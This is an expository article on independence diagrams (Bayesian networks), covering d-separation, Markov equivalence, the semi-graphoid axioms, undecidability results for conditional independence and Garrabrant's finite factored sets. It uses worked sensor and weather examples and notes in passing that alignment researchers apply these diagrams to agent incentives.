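# Independence diagrams and graphical methods for reasoning about agents, causes and decisions

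## What a diagram of independence relations says

An independence diagram is a drawing of variables and arrows that records which variables carry no further information about each other once certain others are known. It is usually called a Bayesian network, belief network or directed acyclic graph (DAG). Statisticians use these diagrams to break a large probability model into smaller ones. Other researchers use them to reason about causes, and decision analysts add nodes for choices and goals. More recently, AI safety researchers have used them to work out what an AI system has an incentive to know or control, and when two agents must share a concept.

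All of this rests on a little probability theory and on one convention about what the absence of an arrow means.

### Two sensors and the weather

A random variable is a quantity that takes one of several values, each with some probability. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines it formally as a function from a space of possible outcomes to a finite set of values. Let the variable S be the weather, which is rain or sun with probability 1/2 each. Two sensors, A and B, each report the weather correctly 90% of the time, and whether one errs has no bearing on whether the other does.

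A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values. There are eight combinations here, and the probability of each is a product. For example, the probability of rain with both sensors correct is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405.

| Reports of A and B | Weather is rain | Weather is sun | Total | Total if the reports were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain, rain | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
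| rain, sun | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| sun, rain | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| sun, sun | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Each sensor reports rain half the time. If the reports were independent, both sensors would report rain with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the actual probability is 0.41. So when A reports rain, B also does with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82.

The picture changes for someone who already knows that it is raining. Both sensors then report rain with probability 0.405/0.5 = 0.81, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.9. A's report no longer helps to predict B's, which reads rain with probability 0.9 whatever A shows. The same holds when the weather is sun. This is conditional independence. In the definition of Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when

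P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z)

for all values x, y and z with P(z) > 0. Put another way, once Z is known, learning Y does not change the probabilities of X. The shorthand is X ⊥ Y | Z. The two sensors satisfy A ⊥ B | S but not A ⊥ B: they agree so often only because they report on the same weather.

### From the chain rule to a diagram

The chain rule of probability splits any joint distribution into a product of conditional ones. For the three variables here it gives

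P(S, A, B) = P(S) P(A | S) P(B | S, A).

This holds for every distribution over three variables, so it carries no information about this one. The independence of the sensors enters at the last factor, where A drops out:

P(S, A, B) = P(S) P(A | S) P(B | S).

A directed acyclic graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The parents of a node are the nodes with an arrow into it. A distribution factorises along the graph when it equals the product of each variable's probability given its parents:

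P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ. The shortened product above is the factorisation along A ← S → B. The full chain rule corresponds to the same drawing with an extra arrow from A to B.

The diagrams can't contain cycles, but Shachter notes in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that any joint distribution can be represented without them. For example, prices and quantities in a market influence each other, which tempts people to draw a cycle. Shachter instead draws a sequence of prices and quantities over time.

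The factorised form takes fewer numbers to specify. With ten sensors of the same kind instead of two, it needs 21 separate numbers, one for the weather and two for each sensor, whereas a full table over the eleven variables needs 2,047.

Pearl and colleagues give a recipe for building such a diagram from any distribution. You put the variables in some order. For each one, you find a smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the remaining earlier ones, and draw an arrow to it from each member of that set. The order S, A, B gives A ← S → B, while the order A, B, S gives a triangle. In the triangle, B needs an arrow from A because the reports are dependent when the weather is unknown, and S needs arrows from both sensors because two reports of rain are better evidence than one (they make rain 98.8% likely, against 90%). Both diagrams are correct, but the triangle has an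 arrow between every pair of variables, so it is true of any distribution over them and doesn't show that the reports are independent once the weather is known.

### Two uses of the same drawing

Most textbooks use a diagram to define a distribution. A modeller draws the arrows, fills in a conditional probability table for each node, and multiplies the conditional probabilities. Pearl (1985) presents the method this way in *Bayesian Networks*, where the product of the separate assessments is a consistent joint distribution from which one can recover each assessment. The graph is then only part of the model, so Everitt and colleagues use "graph" for the structure and "model" for the structure together with its probabilities.

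The other use starts from an existing distribution and treats the diagram as a statement about it, which may be true or false. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, an online post that sets out rules for deriving one diagram from others, uses diagrams this way throughout. A distribution satisfies a diagram when it factorises according to the diagram, so the diagram is shorthand for an equation. One distribution can satisfy many diagrams at once, as the sensors' distribution satisfies both the two-arrow diagram and the triangle. This makes it possible to write proofs with diagrams, by listing several that a distribution satisfies and deriving another from them.

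In either use, a diagram constrains the distribution only through its missing arrows. Leaving out the arrow between A and B means that A ⊥ B | S. The factor P(B | S, A) allows B to depend on A but doesn't require it, so including the arrow adds no constraint. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the extreme case in which all the variables are independent of one another, so their distribution satisfies every diagram over them.

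In a less extreme example from Shachter, a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. The natural diagram has an arrow from each coin to the prize. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of winning at 1/2, so the prize is independent of each coin taken singly. The prize does depend on the two coins together, which determine it completely. An arrow between two variables therefore does not guarantee that they are correlated.

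Pearl and colleagues reserve the name "Bayesian network" for a diagram in which deleting any arrow would assert a false independence, so under their rule the presence of an arrow carries information. Wentworth and Lorell drop this rule. Their convention makes proofs easier, because adding an arrow to a true diagram can never make it false as long as the arrow creates no loop.

Wrongly omitting an arrow can lead to large financial losses. According to Shachter, Friedman's 1956 model of contract bidding, which was accepted for many years, had a hidden assumption that once a company knows its own bid, its competitors' bids give it no further information about what the contract is worth. If S is the contract's value, A the company's bid and B a rival's bid, this is the diagram S → A → B, which has no arrow from S to B and so implies S ⊥ B | A. The sensor example shows why this is wrong, because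 B's report still matters once A's is known. After A reports rain, the probability of rain is 0.9, and B's report raises it to 0.988 if it matches or lowers it to 0.5 if it conflicts. Oil companies had overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the mistake in 1971. Their corrected model has the shape A ← S → B, and it accounts for the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated the value.

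### Measuring how far a diagram is from true

Few real distributions satisfy an interesting diagram exactly. To measure how far a distribution is from satisfying one, we use three quantities from information theory, all in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

- Entropy is the uncertainty in a variable: H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).
- Mutual information is how much of that uncertainty another variable removes on average: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X | Y) = −Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(x | y) is the uncertainty left in X once Y is known.
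- KL divergence measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q: D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

The weather has an entropy of 1 bit. One sensor reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, so the mutual information between the weather and a sensor is 0.53 bits.

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric, so the order matters. Wentworth and Lorell define the error of a diagram by putting the true distribution first and the factorised one second:

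error = D( P(x₁, …, xₙ) ‖ ∏ P(xᵢ | paᵢ) ).

The factors on the right are conditional probabilities taken from P itself. One multiplies them as the diagram specifies and measures how far the product is from P.

Take the diagram over the two sensors alone, with no link between them. It asserts P(A, B) = P(A) P(B), which puts 0.25 in every cell where the true values are 0.41 and 0.09. The error is

2 × 0.41 × log₂(0.41/0.25) + 2 × 0.09 × log₂(0.09/0.25) ≈ 0.585 − 0.265 = 0.32 bits.

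This equals the mutual information between A and B, as it does for any two variables with no arrow between them. With the distributions in the opposite order, the sum would be 0.38 bits. A compression scheme that treats the reports as independent uses 2 bits for each pair, which is 0.32 more than the 1.68 bits the best possible scheme needs.

When the weather, S, is added as a common parent, the diagram A ← S → B has an error of exactly zero. The bidding diagram S → A → B has an error of 0.21 bits, which is how much information B still provides about S once A is known.

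### Three things an arrow can mean

So far an arrow has only described how to write a distribution as a product of probabilities, and on this reading its direction is partly a free choice. The diagram A → S → B stands for P(A) P(S | A) P(B | S). Since P(A) P(S | A) and P(S) P(A | S) both equal P(S, A), this is the same as P(S) P(A | S) P(B | S), the product for A ← S → B. A distribution therefore satisfies one diagram exactly when it satisfies the other. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the example of a widget on an assembly line, where errors at one step cause errors at the next. A diagram that starts at step 3 and runs backwards to step 1 and forwards to step 4 is just as correct about the probabilities as one that follows the production line.

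That equivalence does not hold under the causal reading. An arrow now gives the direction of causation, which Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper explains as meaning that an outside intervention on a node affects its descendants but not its ancestors. Read causally, A → S → B implies that tampering with a sensor changes the weather. Shachter makes the same point with a petrol tank that must be full for a mission to succeed, and a gauge that shows whether it is. The diagrams gauge ← tank → mission and gauge → tank → mission can represent exactly the same probabilities, but if the second were causally right, one could fill the tank by pushing the needle. No amount of passive observation of the three variables could distinguish the two diagrams, so the causal reading needs some outside assumption or experiment.

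People easily slip from one of these readings to another, and the early literature somewhat encouraged this. Pearl's 1985 paper introduces the arrows as signs of direct causal influence, and a few lines later uses them to define a product of probabilities. *Beware of the DAG!* (Dawid, 2010) argues for cleanly separating formal causal language from intuitive causal assumptions. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) uses "reification" for the error of reading meaning into arrows that are only part of the notation, and also warns against drifting from one interpretation of a graph to another.

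The third reading applies to decision problems. Suppose someone looks at sensor A and then decides whether to take an umbrella. In an influence diagram, which has special nodes for decisions and goals, an arrow from A to the umbrella decision is an information link, meaning that the person sees A before choosing. The choice need not respond to A, and Shachter warns against reading an arrow that points to a decision as showing what the decision "depends upon". The substantial claim again comes from a missing arrow, since the absence of one from S to the decision means that the person cannot see the weather directly.

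Adding a link from sensor B shows that the presence of an arrow guarantees little. Suppose the payoff is 1 when the choice suits the weather and 0 otherwise. Someone who sees only A does best to follow it, and scores 0.9 on average. Someone who sees both sensors also averages 0.9, because when the two disagree, both kinds of weather are equally likely. With these payoffs, B adds no value even though it provides 0.21 bits of information about the weather beyond what A provides.

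A single diagram often mixes these readings. The arrow into the umbrella decision represents information, while the arrow from the decision to the payoff is causal. The arrow from S to A could be either statistical or causal. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) notes that influence diagrams do not in general have a causal meaning, and uses the term "causal influence diagram" for those whose arrows are assumed to reflect the causal structure of the environment.

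### Where the diagrams came from

Shachter reports that Wright, in the 1920s and 1930s, and Good, in 1961, are usually credited with the idea of factorising a joint distribution along a directed graph. The modern subject grew from three sources that merged during the 1980s.

One was algebraic. *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory* (Dawid, 1979) showed that a few simple properties of conditional independence form a framework for much of the theory of statistical inference. The version that Pearl and colleagues later credited to Dawid has four properties.

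- Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z.
- Decomposition: if X ⊥ {Y, W} | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z.
- Weak union: if X ⊥ {Y, W} | Z, then X ⊥ Y | {Z, W}.
- Contraction: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | {Z, Y}, then X ⊥ {Y, W} | Z.

In the contest with two coins, the prize is independent of each coin but not of the pair. The converse of decomposition is therefore false, which is why contraction needs its second condition in that form. Researchers once conjectured that the four properties were enough to derive every independence that follows from a given list. Pearl and colleagues report that Studený refuted this, and that a sufficient finite set of axioms seemed unlikely to exist.

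Another source was artificial intelligence. Pearl (1982), in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, looked for rules by which a network of simple processors could update its probabilities in a single pass when new evidence arrived. His 1985 paper added an argument from psychology. A person who hesitates to put a number on the probability of A given B can usually say at once whether A and B are related once C is known. Pearl concluded that judgements of dependence are more basic than the numbers attached to them. Formal results followed within a few years. They included d-separation, a test that identifies the independencies a diagram implies by checking whether paths in it are blocked.

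The nodes for choices and goals came from decision analysis. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates the first use of influence diagrams to 1973, when analysts modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to put a value on information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. There were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of a paper from the early 1980s, present the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can read.

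Two lines of alignment research have since used these methods in different ways. The incentive analysis of Everitt and colleagues relies on the causal and decision readings. Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help someone choose well, whereas Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do when training optimises it for a given objective. For example, they ask whether a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks has an incentive to shift the user's opinions.

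Wentworth and Lorell need only the statistical reading, in which diagrams are statements about a given distribution. They imagine two agents who make identical predictions about what they observe but explain it with different internal variables, much as two people might explain the sensors' agreement in different terms. They ask when one agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is. They answer with two conditions, each written as a diagram, and call a variable that meets both a natural latent.

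## Reading independence relations from one diagram

The factorisation represented by a diagram usually implies many more independence relations than a reader can see at a glance. The reader could derive them with algebra, but d-separation lets the reader find them from the diagram alone.

We can illustrate this by adding two variables to the weather example. The sensors A and B now feed an alarm C, which usually sounds if at least one of them reports rain. A neighbour usually takes in her washing when she hears the alarm, and D records whether she does. The diagram has five arrows: S → A, S → B, A → C, B → C and C → D.

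### Blocked and open paths

A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. The nodes between its ends determine whether it can carry information.

- At a chain, X → Z → Y, the path is open until Z is known. Knowing Z blocks it.
- At a fork, X ← Z → Y, the path is also open until Z is known.
- At a collider, X → Z ← Y, where two arrows meet head to head, the path starts out blocked. Knowing Z, or any descendant of Z, opens it.

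A single blocking node blocks a whole path. Two variables are d-separated given a set of known variables when every path between them is blocked, and two sets of variables are d-separated when this holds for every pair with one variable from each set. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013) note in *d-Separation*, an online republication of work from the late 1980s, that paths that visit a node twice need no checking, because if one is open, so is a path that repeats no node.

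The collider rule is the least intuitive of the three. It is easier to follow with two fair coins, A and B, in place of the sensors. Each coin shows 0 or 1, and C is 1 when at least one coin shows 1. The coins are independent, and A shows 1 with probability 1/2. Learning that C = 1 rules out the outcome in which both show 0. Three equally likely outcomes remain, and A shows 1 in two of them, so the probability rises to 2/3. Learning that B = 1 as well leaves only two outcomes, and the probability falls back to 1/2, because B already accounts for C being 1. If B is 0 instead, A must be 1. On average, B provides 0.19 bits of information about A once C is known, and none before.

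The same thing happens, more weakly, when we know only a descendant of C. If D is a report of C that is right 90% of the time, learning that D = 1 raises the probability that A shows 1 to 0.64, and then learning that B = 1 brings it back to 1/2.

In the alarm diagram, two paths join the sensors: A ← S → B and A → C ← B. Knowing the weather, S, blocks the first path, and the second stays blocked as long as nobody knows C or D, so A ⊥ B | S still holds. Also observing D, whether the neighbour brings in her washing, opens the path through C. If the alarm and the neighbour never fail, then on a sunny day when the washing comes in, the probability that sensor A reported rain is 0.1/0.19 = 0.53. Learning that B reported rain lowers this probability to 0.1.

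### The same test without paths

Large diagrams have too many paths to list by hand. *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (2013) describes an equivalent test, which it credits to Lauritzen and colleagues. To check whether X and Y are d-separated given Z:

1. Keep only X, Y, Z and their ancestors, and delete everything else.
2. Join every two nodes that share a child.
3. Drop the arrowheads.
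4. Delete the nodes in Z, and look for a route from X to Y.

X and Y are d-separated exactly when no route remains between them. The undirected graph after step 3 is called the moral graph because it "marries" the parents of each child. Step 1 removes any collider that has nothing of interest below it, so such colliders can't create a connection. At each remaining collider, the new link between the parents lets a route bypass the collider. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) proves the equivalence by converting paths of one kind into paths of the other.

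Here are both tests on the alarm diagram.

| Variables | Known | Path test | Moral graph test | d-separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | S | S blocks one path, C blocks the other | only A – S – B survives step 3, and deleting S cuts it | yes |
| A and B | S, D | A → C ← B is open, because D is below C | the link A – B, added in step 2, remains | no |
| S and D | C | C blocks every path | deleting C isolates D | yes |
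| S and D | A | S → B → C → D is open | S – B – C – D remains | no |

The choice between the tests is mostly a matter of convenience. According to Geiger and colleagues, a computer can run the path test in time proportional to the number of arrows. The moral graph may need a number of links that grows with the square of the number of nodes, but it is harder to get wrong when working by hand. The usual mistake is to join the parents before deleting the irrelevant nodes, which in the first row of the table would leave a link between A and B and give the wrong answer.

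Geiger and colleagues also use d-separation to find which probability tables a calculation needs. They give each node an extra parent that stands for the numbers in its table, and check whether that parent is d-separated from the variable of interest. Inferring the weather from sensor A requires only the tables for S and A, while inferring it from the neighbour's washing requires all five. An analyst can use this check to avoid asking experts for numbers that won't affect the result.

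### What the test guarantees

The test has two guarantees, and they differ in strength.

- Soundness: if X and Y are d-separated given Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z in every distribution that satisfies the diagram.
- Completeness: if they are not d-separated, then X and Y are dependent given Z in at least one distribution that satisfies the diagram.

Any independence the test confirms therefore holds in every distribution that satisfies the diagram. If the test doesn't confirm an independence, the diagram doesn't guarantee it, but it may still hold in a particular distribution.

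For example, suppose a drug X causes a side effect M in half the people who take it, and M never occurs without the drug. Patients who don't take the drug recover with probability 0.5. Those who take it recover with probability 0.7 if they escape the side effect and 0.3 if they don't. The diagram has arrows X → M, X → Y and M → Y, where Y is recovery, so nothing separates X from Y. Yet recovery is independent of the drug, because the benefit and harm cancel exactly, and patients who take it also recover with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the 0.7 were 0.71, recovery would depend on the drug.

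A distribution is faithful to a diagram when its independencies are exactly those given by d-separation in the diagram. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, show that every diagram has at least one faithful distribution. This is stronger than completeness as stated above, which would allow a different distribution for each dependence. It does not establish that a given distribution is faithful, so inferring a dependence from an open path requires an additional assumption. Proofs in the style of Wentworth and Lorell avoid this assumption because they use diagrams only to conclude that variables are independent.

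D-separation is also complete only if nothing is known beyond the diagram's factorisation. If some variables are exact functions of others, more independencies follow than d-separation identifies.

### Diagrams that make the same claims

Two diagrams over the same variables are Markov equivalent when exactly the same distributions satisfy both. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that this happens exactly when the diagrams have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two parents are not linked. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) calls such a collider an immorality, in keeping with the term "moral graph".

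The chain A → S → B, its reversal A ← S ← B and the fork A ← S → B have the same two links and no colliders, so all three are equivalent. The collider A → S ← B has the same links but implies a different relation, A ⊥ B, and does not determine whether A and B are independent once S is known. The collider diagram is false for the weather sensors.

Colliders whose parents are linked don't affect whether two diagrams are equivalent, because the link already allows the parents to be dependent. Any two triangles are therefore equivalent.

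In the alarm diagram, one can reverse S → A or S → B, but not both, since that would make S a collider with unjoined parents. The two arrows into C must stay because they already form a collider, and C → D must stay because reversing it would create new colliders at C. This leaves three equivalent diagrams, including the original, which agree on the direction of three of the five arrows. Someone who knew the distribution, and assumed it was faithful to some diagram over these variables, could recover those three directions from the probabilities alone, but not the other two.

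### Rules that need no diagram

Given a list of independence statements but no diagram, one can derive further statements by using the four properties that came out of Dawid's work (symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction) as rules of inference. Pearl and Paz called a set of statements closed under these rules a semi-graphoid, and the rules are usually known as the semi-graphoid axioms.

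The alarm example shows how they work together. In any diagram, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, which here gives two starting statements, S ⊥ C | {A, B} and D ⊥ {S, A, B} | C. The aim is to show that knowing the weather adds no information about the neighbour's behaviour once both sensor readings are known.

1. Weak union moves A and B from the independent group into the condition: D ⊥ S | {A, B, C}.
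2. Symmetry turns this round: S ⊥ D | {A, B, C}.
3. Contraction combines it with S ⊥ C | {A, B} to give S ⊥ {C, D} | {A, B}.
4. Decomposition drops C: S ⊥ D | {A, B}.

D-separation gives the same answer in one step, since A and B between them block every path from S to D.

A semi-graphoid that also satisfies a fifth rule, intersection, is a graphoid. Under this rule, if X ⊥ Y | {Z, W} and X ⊥ W | {Z, Y}, then X ⊥ {Y, W} | Z. The rule is valid when every combination of values has positive probability, but it can fail otherwise. For example, let X be a fair coin and let Y and W both be exact copies of it, with Z empty. Once either copy is known, the other adds no information about X, so both premises hold. But Y and W together determine X, so the conclusion is false. The rule fails here because Y and W never differ, so it is impossible to observe what happens to X when only one of them changes.

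The rule is unsafe on real data even when all probabilities are positive. If each copy is independently wrong 1% of the time, each premise is off by only 0.06 bits, but the conclusion is off by 0.98 bits. Near-copies are common in practice, so the rule is best avoided wherever they may occur.

### What directed diagrams cannot express

Some ordinary patterns of independence don't fit any directed diagram. Suppose four people, W, X, Y and Z, sit round a table in that order and vote yes or no. Each pattern of votes has a probability proportional to 2 raised to the number of neighbouring pairs that agree. If X and Z both vote yes, then W votes yes with probability 4/5, however Y votes. In general, the votes of people who sit opposite each other are independent once the other two votes are known: W ⊥ Y | {X, Z} and X ⊥ Z | {W, Y}. When no votes are known, opposite people agree with probability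 0.61, so their votes are dependent.

A true diagram that showed both independencies would need a link between each pair of neighbours and none across the table. Since its arrows can't form a loop, at least one person must have two arrows coming in and none going out. If that person is X, the diagram contains W → X ← Y. Knowing X then opens a path between W and Y, so the diagram no longer implies W ⊥ Y | {X, Z}. It also implies, falsely, that W and Y are independent in some situation where X is unknown. Adding an arrow between W and Y removes this false implication, but the diagram then shows only the independence of X and Z.

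An undirected graph whose links form a square expresses this pattern exactly. But undirected graphs can't express a collider. Studený (2013), in *Semigraphoids are Two-Antecedental Approximations of Stochastic Conditional Independence Models*, points out that neither kind of graph can express every pattern that probability distributions produce.

A square can also come from a directed diagram with more variables. *Deciding Morality of Graphs is NP-complete* (2013) uses the fact that a moral graph can contain a square with no diagonals only if at least one side links two variables that have no arrow between them but are both parents of some further variable. In the voting example, that further variable might be whether a record of the vote survives. If records are more likely to survive when W and Z agree, and a researcher sees only votes with surviving records, then W and Z will look like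 neighbours even if they never influenced each other.

Exclusive or (XOR) causes a different problem. In Shachter's contest, where two matching coins win a prize, each pair of variables is independent but any two determine the third. The diagram with an arrow from each coin to the prize is true, but it shows only the independence between the coins. Two other diagrams, each with a coin as the collider, are also true, and each shows only one of the three independencies. A researcher who tests the variables two at a time will find no dependence and may draw no arrows. A diagram without arrows has an error of 1 bit, which is all the information that two of the variables carry about the third.

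### Why no finite list of rules is enough

Studený refuted the conjecture that the semi-graphoid axioms are enough, which came from Pearl and Paz, by finding a valid rule that the axioms miss:

if X ⊥ Y | Z, X ⊥ Z | W and X ⊥ W | Y, then X ⊥ Z | Y.

Mutual information gives a short proof. If X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y carries no information about X beyond what Z carries, so I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z). The other two premises likewise give I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; W) and I(X; W) ≤ I(X; Y). These inequalities form a cycle, so all three quantities are equal. By the first premise, Y and Z together carry as much information about X as Z alone, which is the same amount as Y alone. Z therefore carries no information about X beyond what Y carries, so X ⊥ Z | Y.

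The same argument works for a circle of four or more variables, which gives a valid rule with as many premises as variables. Wong and Wang (2013), in *On Axiomatization of Probabilistic Conditional Independencies*, set out such a family of rules and explain why no finite list of rules can derive them all. If one removes any premise from a circle, the rest imply only what each implies by itself. Suppose the longest rule on a finite list has ten premises. No rule on the list can use all the premises of an eleven-member circle at once, so the list yields only what each premise implies by itself.

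Wong and Wang make this argument about dependencies between columns in a database. These dependencies resemble conditional independence, but each has valid inferences that the other lacks, so the result for probabilities depends on Studený's proof, published in 1992. Sullivant (2007), in *Gaussian conditional independence relations have no finite complete characterization*, proved the same for variables with a joint normal distribution, where more inferences are valid and a finite list had seemed more plausible.

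The axioms are still useful for much practical work. Studený shows that they capture everything that follows from any two independence statements, so any missing rule must have at least three premises. Geiger and Pearl show that d-separation finds every consequence of the kind of list one reads off a single diagram.

### Why no algorithm is enough

Two independent proofs in 2022 showed that the problem of checking whether a given inference is valid is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every input. The need for an infinite list of rules had not by itself ruled out such an algorithm.

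Li (2022), in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication*, shows that independence statements can encode algebra. His building block generalises XOR to three variables that are pairwise independent, where any two determine the third. Makowski (2024), in *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities*, gives a short proof that such variables must be uniform. Take any values x and y, and let z be the third value they determine. Since any two determine the third, P(x, z) = P(x, y, z) = P(y, z). By independence, P(x) P(z) = P(y) P(z), so P(x) = P(y). Since x and y were arbitrary, all values are equally likely.

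One example of such a triple is X, Y and X + Y, where addition wraps round as on a clock. Li links seven variables in overlapping triples, which forces them to behave like sums in a consistent system of addition and lets him write equations as independence statements. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide whether one equation follows from others in every finite monoid (a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element). An algorithm for independence statements would solve that problem too, so none exists.

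In *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids*, Kühne and Yashfe (2022) use a similar undecidable problem about finite groups to show that no algorithm can decide whether the ranks in a matroid, an abstract version of linear independence among vectors, match the entropies of some set of random variables. An algorithm for deciding independence implications could also decide this, so none can exist.

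These proofs and some related ones differ in what they cover.

| Result | What is given | Which variables | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 2022 | a list of statements, each about non-overlapping sets | any finite number of values, with no upper limit | undecidable |
| Kühne and Yashfe | a list of statements whose sets may overlap, so that X ⊥ X \| Y can say that Y determines X | discrete | undecidable |
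| Makowski | a list of statements | an upper limit on the values of every variable | decidable, but not in polynomial time |

For the problem to be decidable, the limit on the number of values has to apply to every variable. *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication* (2021) had already shown that the problem is undecidable if only one variable has a limit. If every variable has a limit, checking an inference becomes a question about finitely many polynomial equations in the probabilities, which a known procedure can settle. Makowski's lower bound on the problem's difficulty holds even when every variable is binary.

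Independence statements that come from a single diagram are easier to handle than arbitrary lists, since d-separation quickly answers every question about what follows from them. But Li (2024) proves in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* that whether an independence follows is already undecidable for two diagrams over the same variables, even if the question concerns only single variables. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, one could in principle construct two particular, enormous diagrams for which those axioms can neither prove nor refute that a certain independence follows.

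People can still prove particular inferences, as with Studený's rule above. A computer can also disprove false ones by searching through larger and larger distributions until it finds a counterexample. But if an inference is valid, the search never ends, and the computer can never determine that it should stop.

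## Handling variables that are functions of one another

D-separation finds every independence that a diagram implies, but only among the variables chosen as nodes, and only when no node is an exact function of others. Models of agents and physical systems often break both conditions. For example, an agent's summary of a situation is a function of the details, and the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles. In 2021 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed finite factored sets for such cases. They replace the diagram with a grid of possible worlds and treat every variable definable on the grid in the same way.

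### What d-separation misses

Suppose the alarm C responds only to T, the number of sensors that report rain. The natural diagram has arrows from the sensor readings A and B to T, and from T to C. Someone who knows T learns nothing more about C from the separate readings, so {A, B} ⊥ C | T. Someone who knows both readings can work out T, so T ⊥ C | {A, B}. The first independence follows from d-separation, but the second does not, because an arrow connects T directly to C.

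No other diagram over these variables does better, because d-separation always obeys the intersection rule. Any diagram that implied both statements would also imply C ⊥ {A, B, T}, which is false unless the alarm doesn't depend on the sensors. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about the average of several quantities in *Factored Space Models*, and conclude that when some variables are functions of others, generally no diagram has d-separations that match the independencies exactly.

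A fixed list of nodes can also leave out the variable that matters. Let G be whether the two sensors agree. They agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 in both rain and sun, so G is independent of the weather. A diagram over S, A and B can't show this independence because it has no node for G. Adding G as a child of A and B doesn't show it either, because the path S → A → G is open.

Geiger, Verma and Pearl devised a stronger test, D-separation with a capital D, for nodes that are exact functions of other nodes. But Mayer (2024) points out in *A Theory of Structural Independence* that this test doesn't specify the functions, and here the choice of function matters. Whether at least one sensor reports rain is also a function of A and B, and it depends on the weather, with a probability of 0.99 in rain and 0.19 in sun.

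### Worlds on a grid

A single sensor reports the weather in a drier place, where it rains 30% of the time. X is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. Z is 1 if the sensor errs, which happens with probability 0.1 whether or not it rains. The report is Y = X xor Z, so it is 1 (rain) when exactly one of X and Z is 1. There are four possible worlds.

| | Report right (Z = 0) | Report wrong (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
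| Sun (X = 0) | reads sun (Y = 0): 0.63 | reads rain (Y = 1): 0.07 |
| Rain (X = 1) | reads rain (Y = 1): 0.27 | reads sun (Y = 0): 0.03 |

A partition puts each world in exactly one group. Each variable gives a partition by grouping the worlds where it has the same value. The rows are the partition for X, the columns are the partition for Z, and the two diagonals are the partition for Y. Garrabrant treats a variable as just its partition, so two variables that are copies of each other count as one.

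A factorisation is a set of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one group from each always leaves exactly one world. Each factor must have at least two groups. The rows and columns form a factorisation because every row crosses every column in exactly one cell. The rows and diagonals also form one, and so do the columns and diagonals. The only other factorisation of four worlds has a single factor that puts each world in its own group.

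A factored set is a set of worlds with one chosen factorisation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant describes the factors as independent sources of randomness from which everything else is built up. The rows and columns fit that description here, since each probability in the table is the product of a row probability and a column probability, such as 0.27 = 0.3 × 0.9, but the other two pairs don't fit it.

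With the rows and columns as factors, three definitions follow.

- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. The history of X is the row factor, the history of Z is the column factor, and the history of Y contains both.
- Two variables are orthogonal when their histories have no factor in common. X and Z are orthogonal, but Y is orthogonal to neither of them.
- One variable is before another when its history is contained in the other's. It is strictly before if the other's history also has a factor that its own lacks. The weather and the error are both strictly before the report.

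X is no later than Y in the sense that, if someone reveals the factors one by one, in any order, the value of X always becomes certain no later than the value of Y. This notion of time doesn't refer to clocks. A summary is never later than what it summarises, because whatever fixes the details fixes the summary too.

Garrabrant hoped that this last property would remove loops from models of agents. When someone plays Go, a prediction of the outcome influences the move, and the move influences the outcome. Adding an arrow from the outcome back to the prediction, to represent the prediction's accuracy, would close a loop. Garrabrant said on AXRP that the prediction is instead a coarse version of the outcome. The prediction's history is then contained in the outcome's history, so the prediction comes earlier.

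### Histories once something is known

Conditioning can tie together factors that were independent. A report of rain leaves only the two worlds on one diagonal, and in those worlds the sensor has erred if and only if it is sunny. The history of a variable given an event is therefore the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions:

1. Within the event, these factors fix the variable.
2. The event contains every combination of what these factors can still be with what the other factors can still be.

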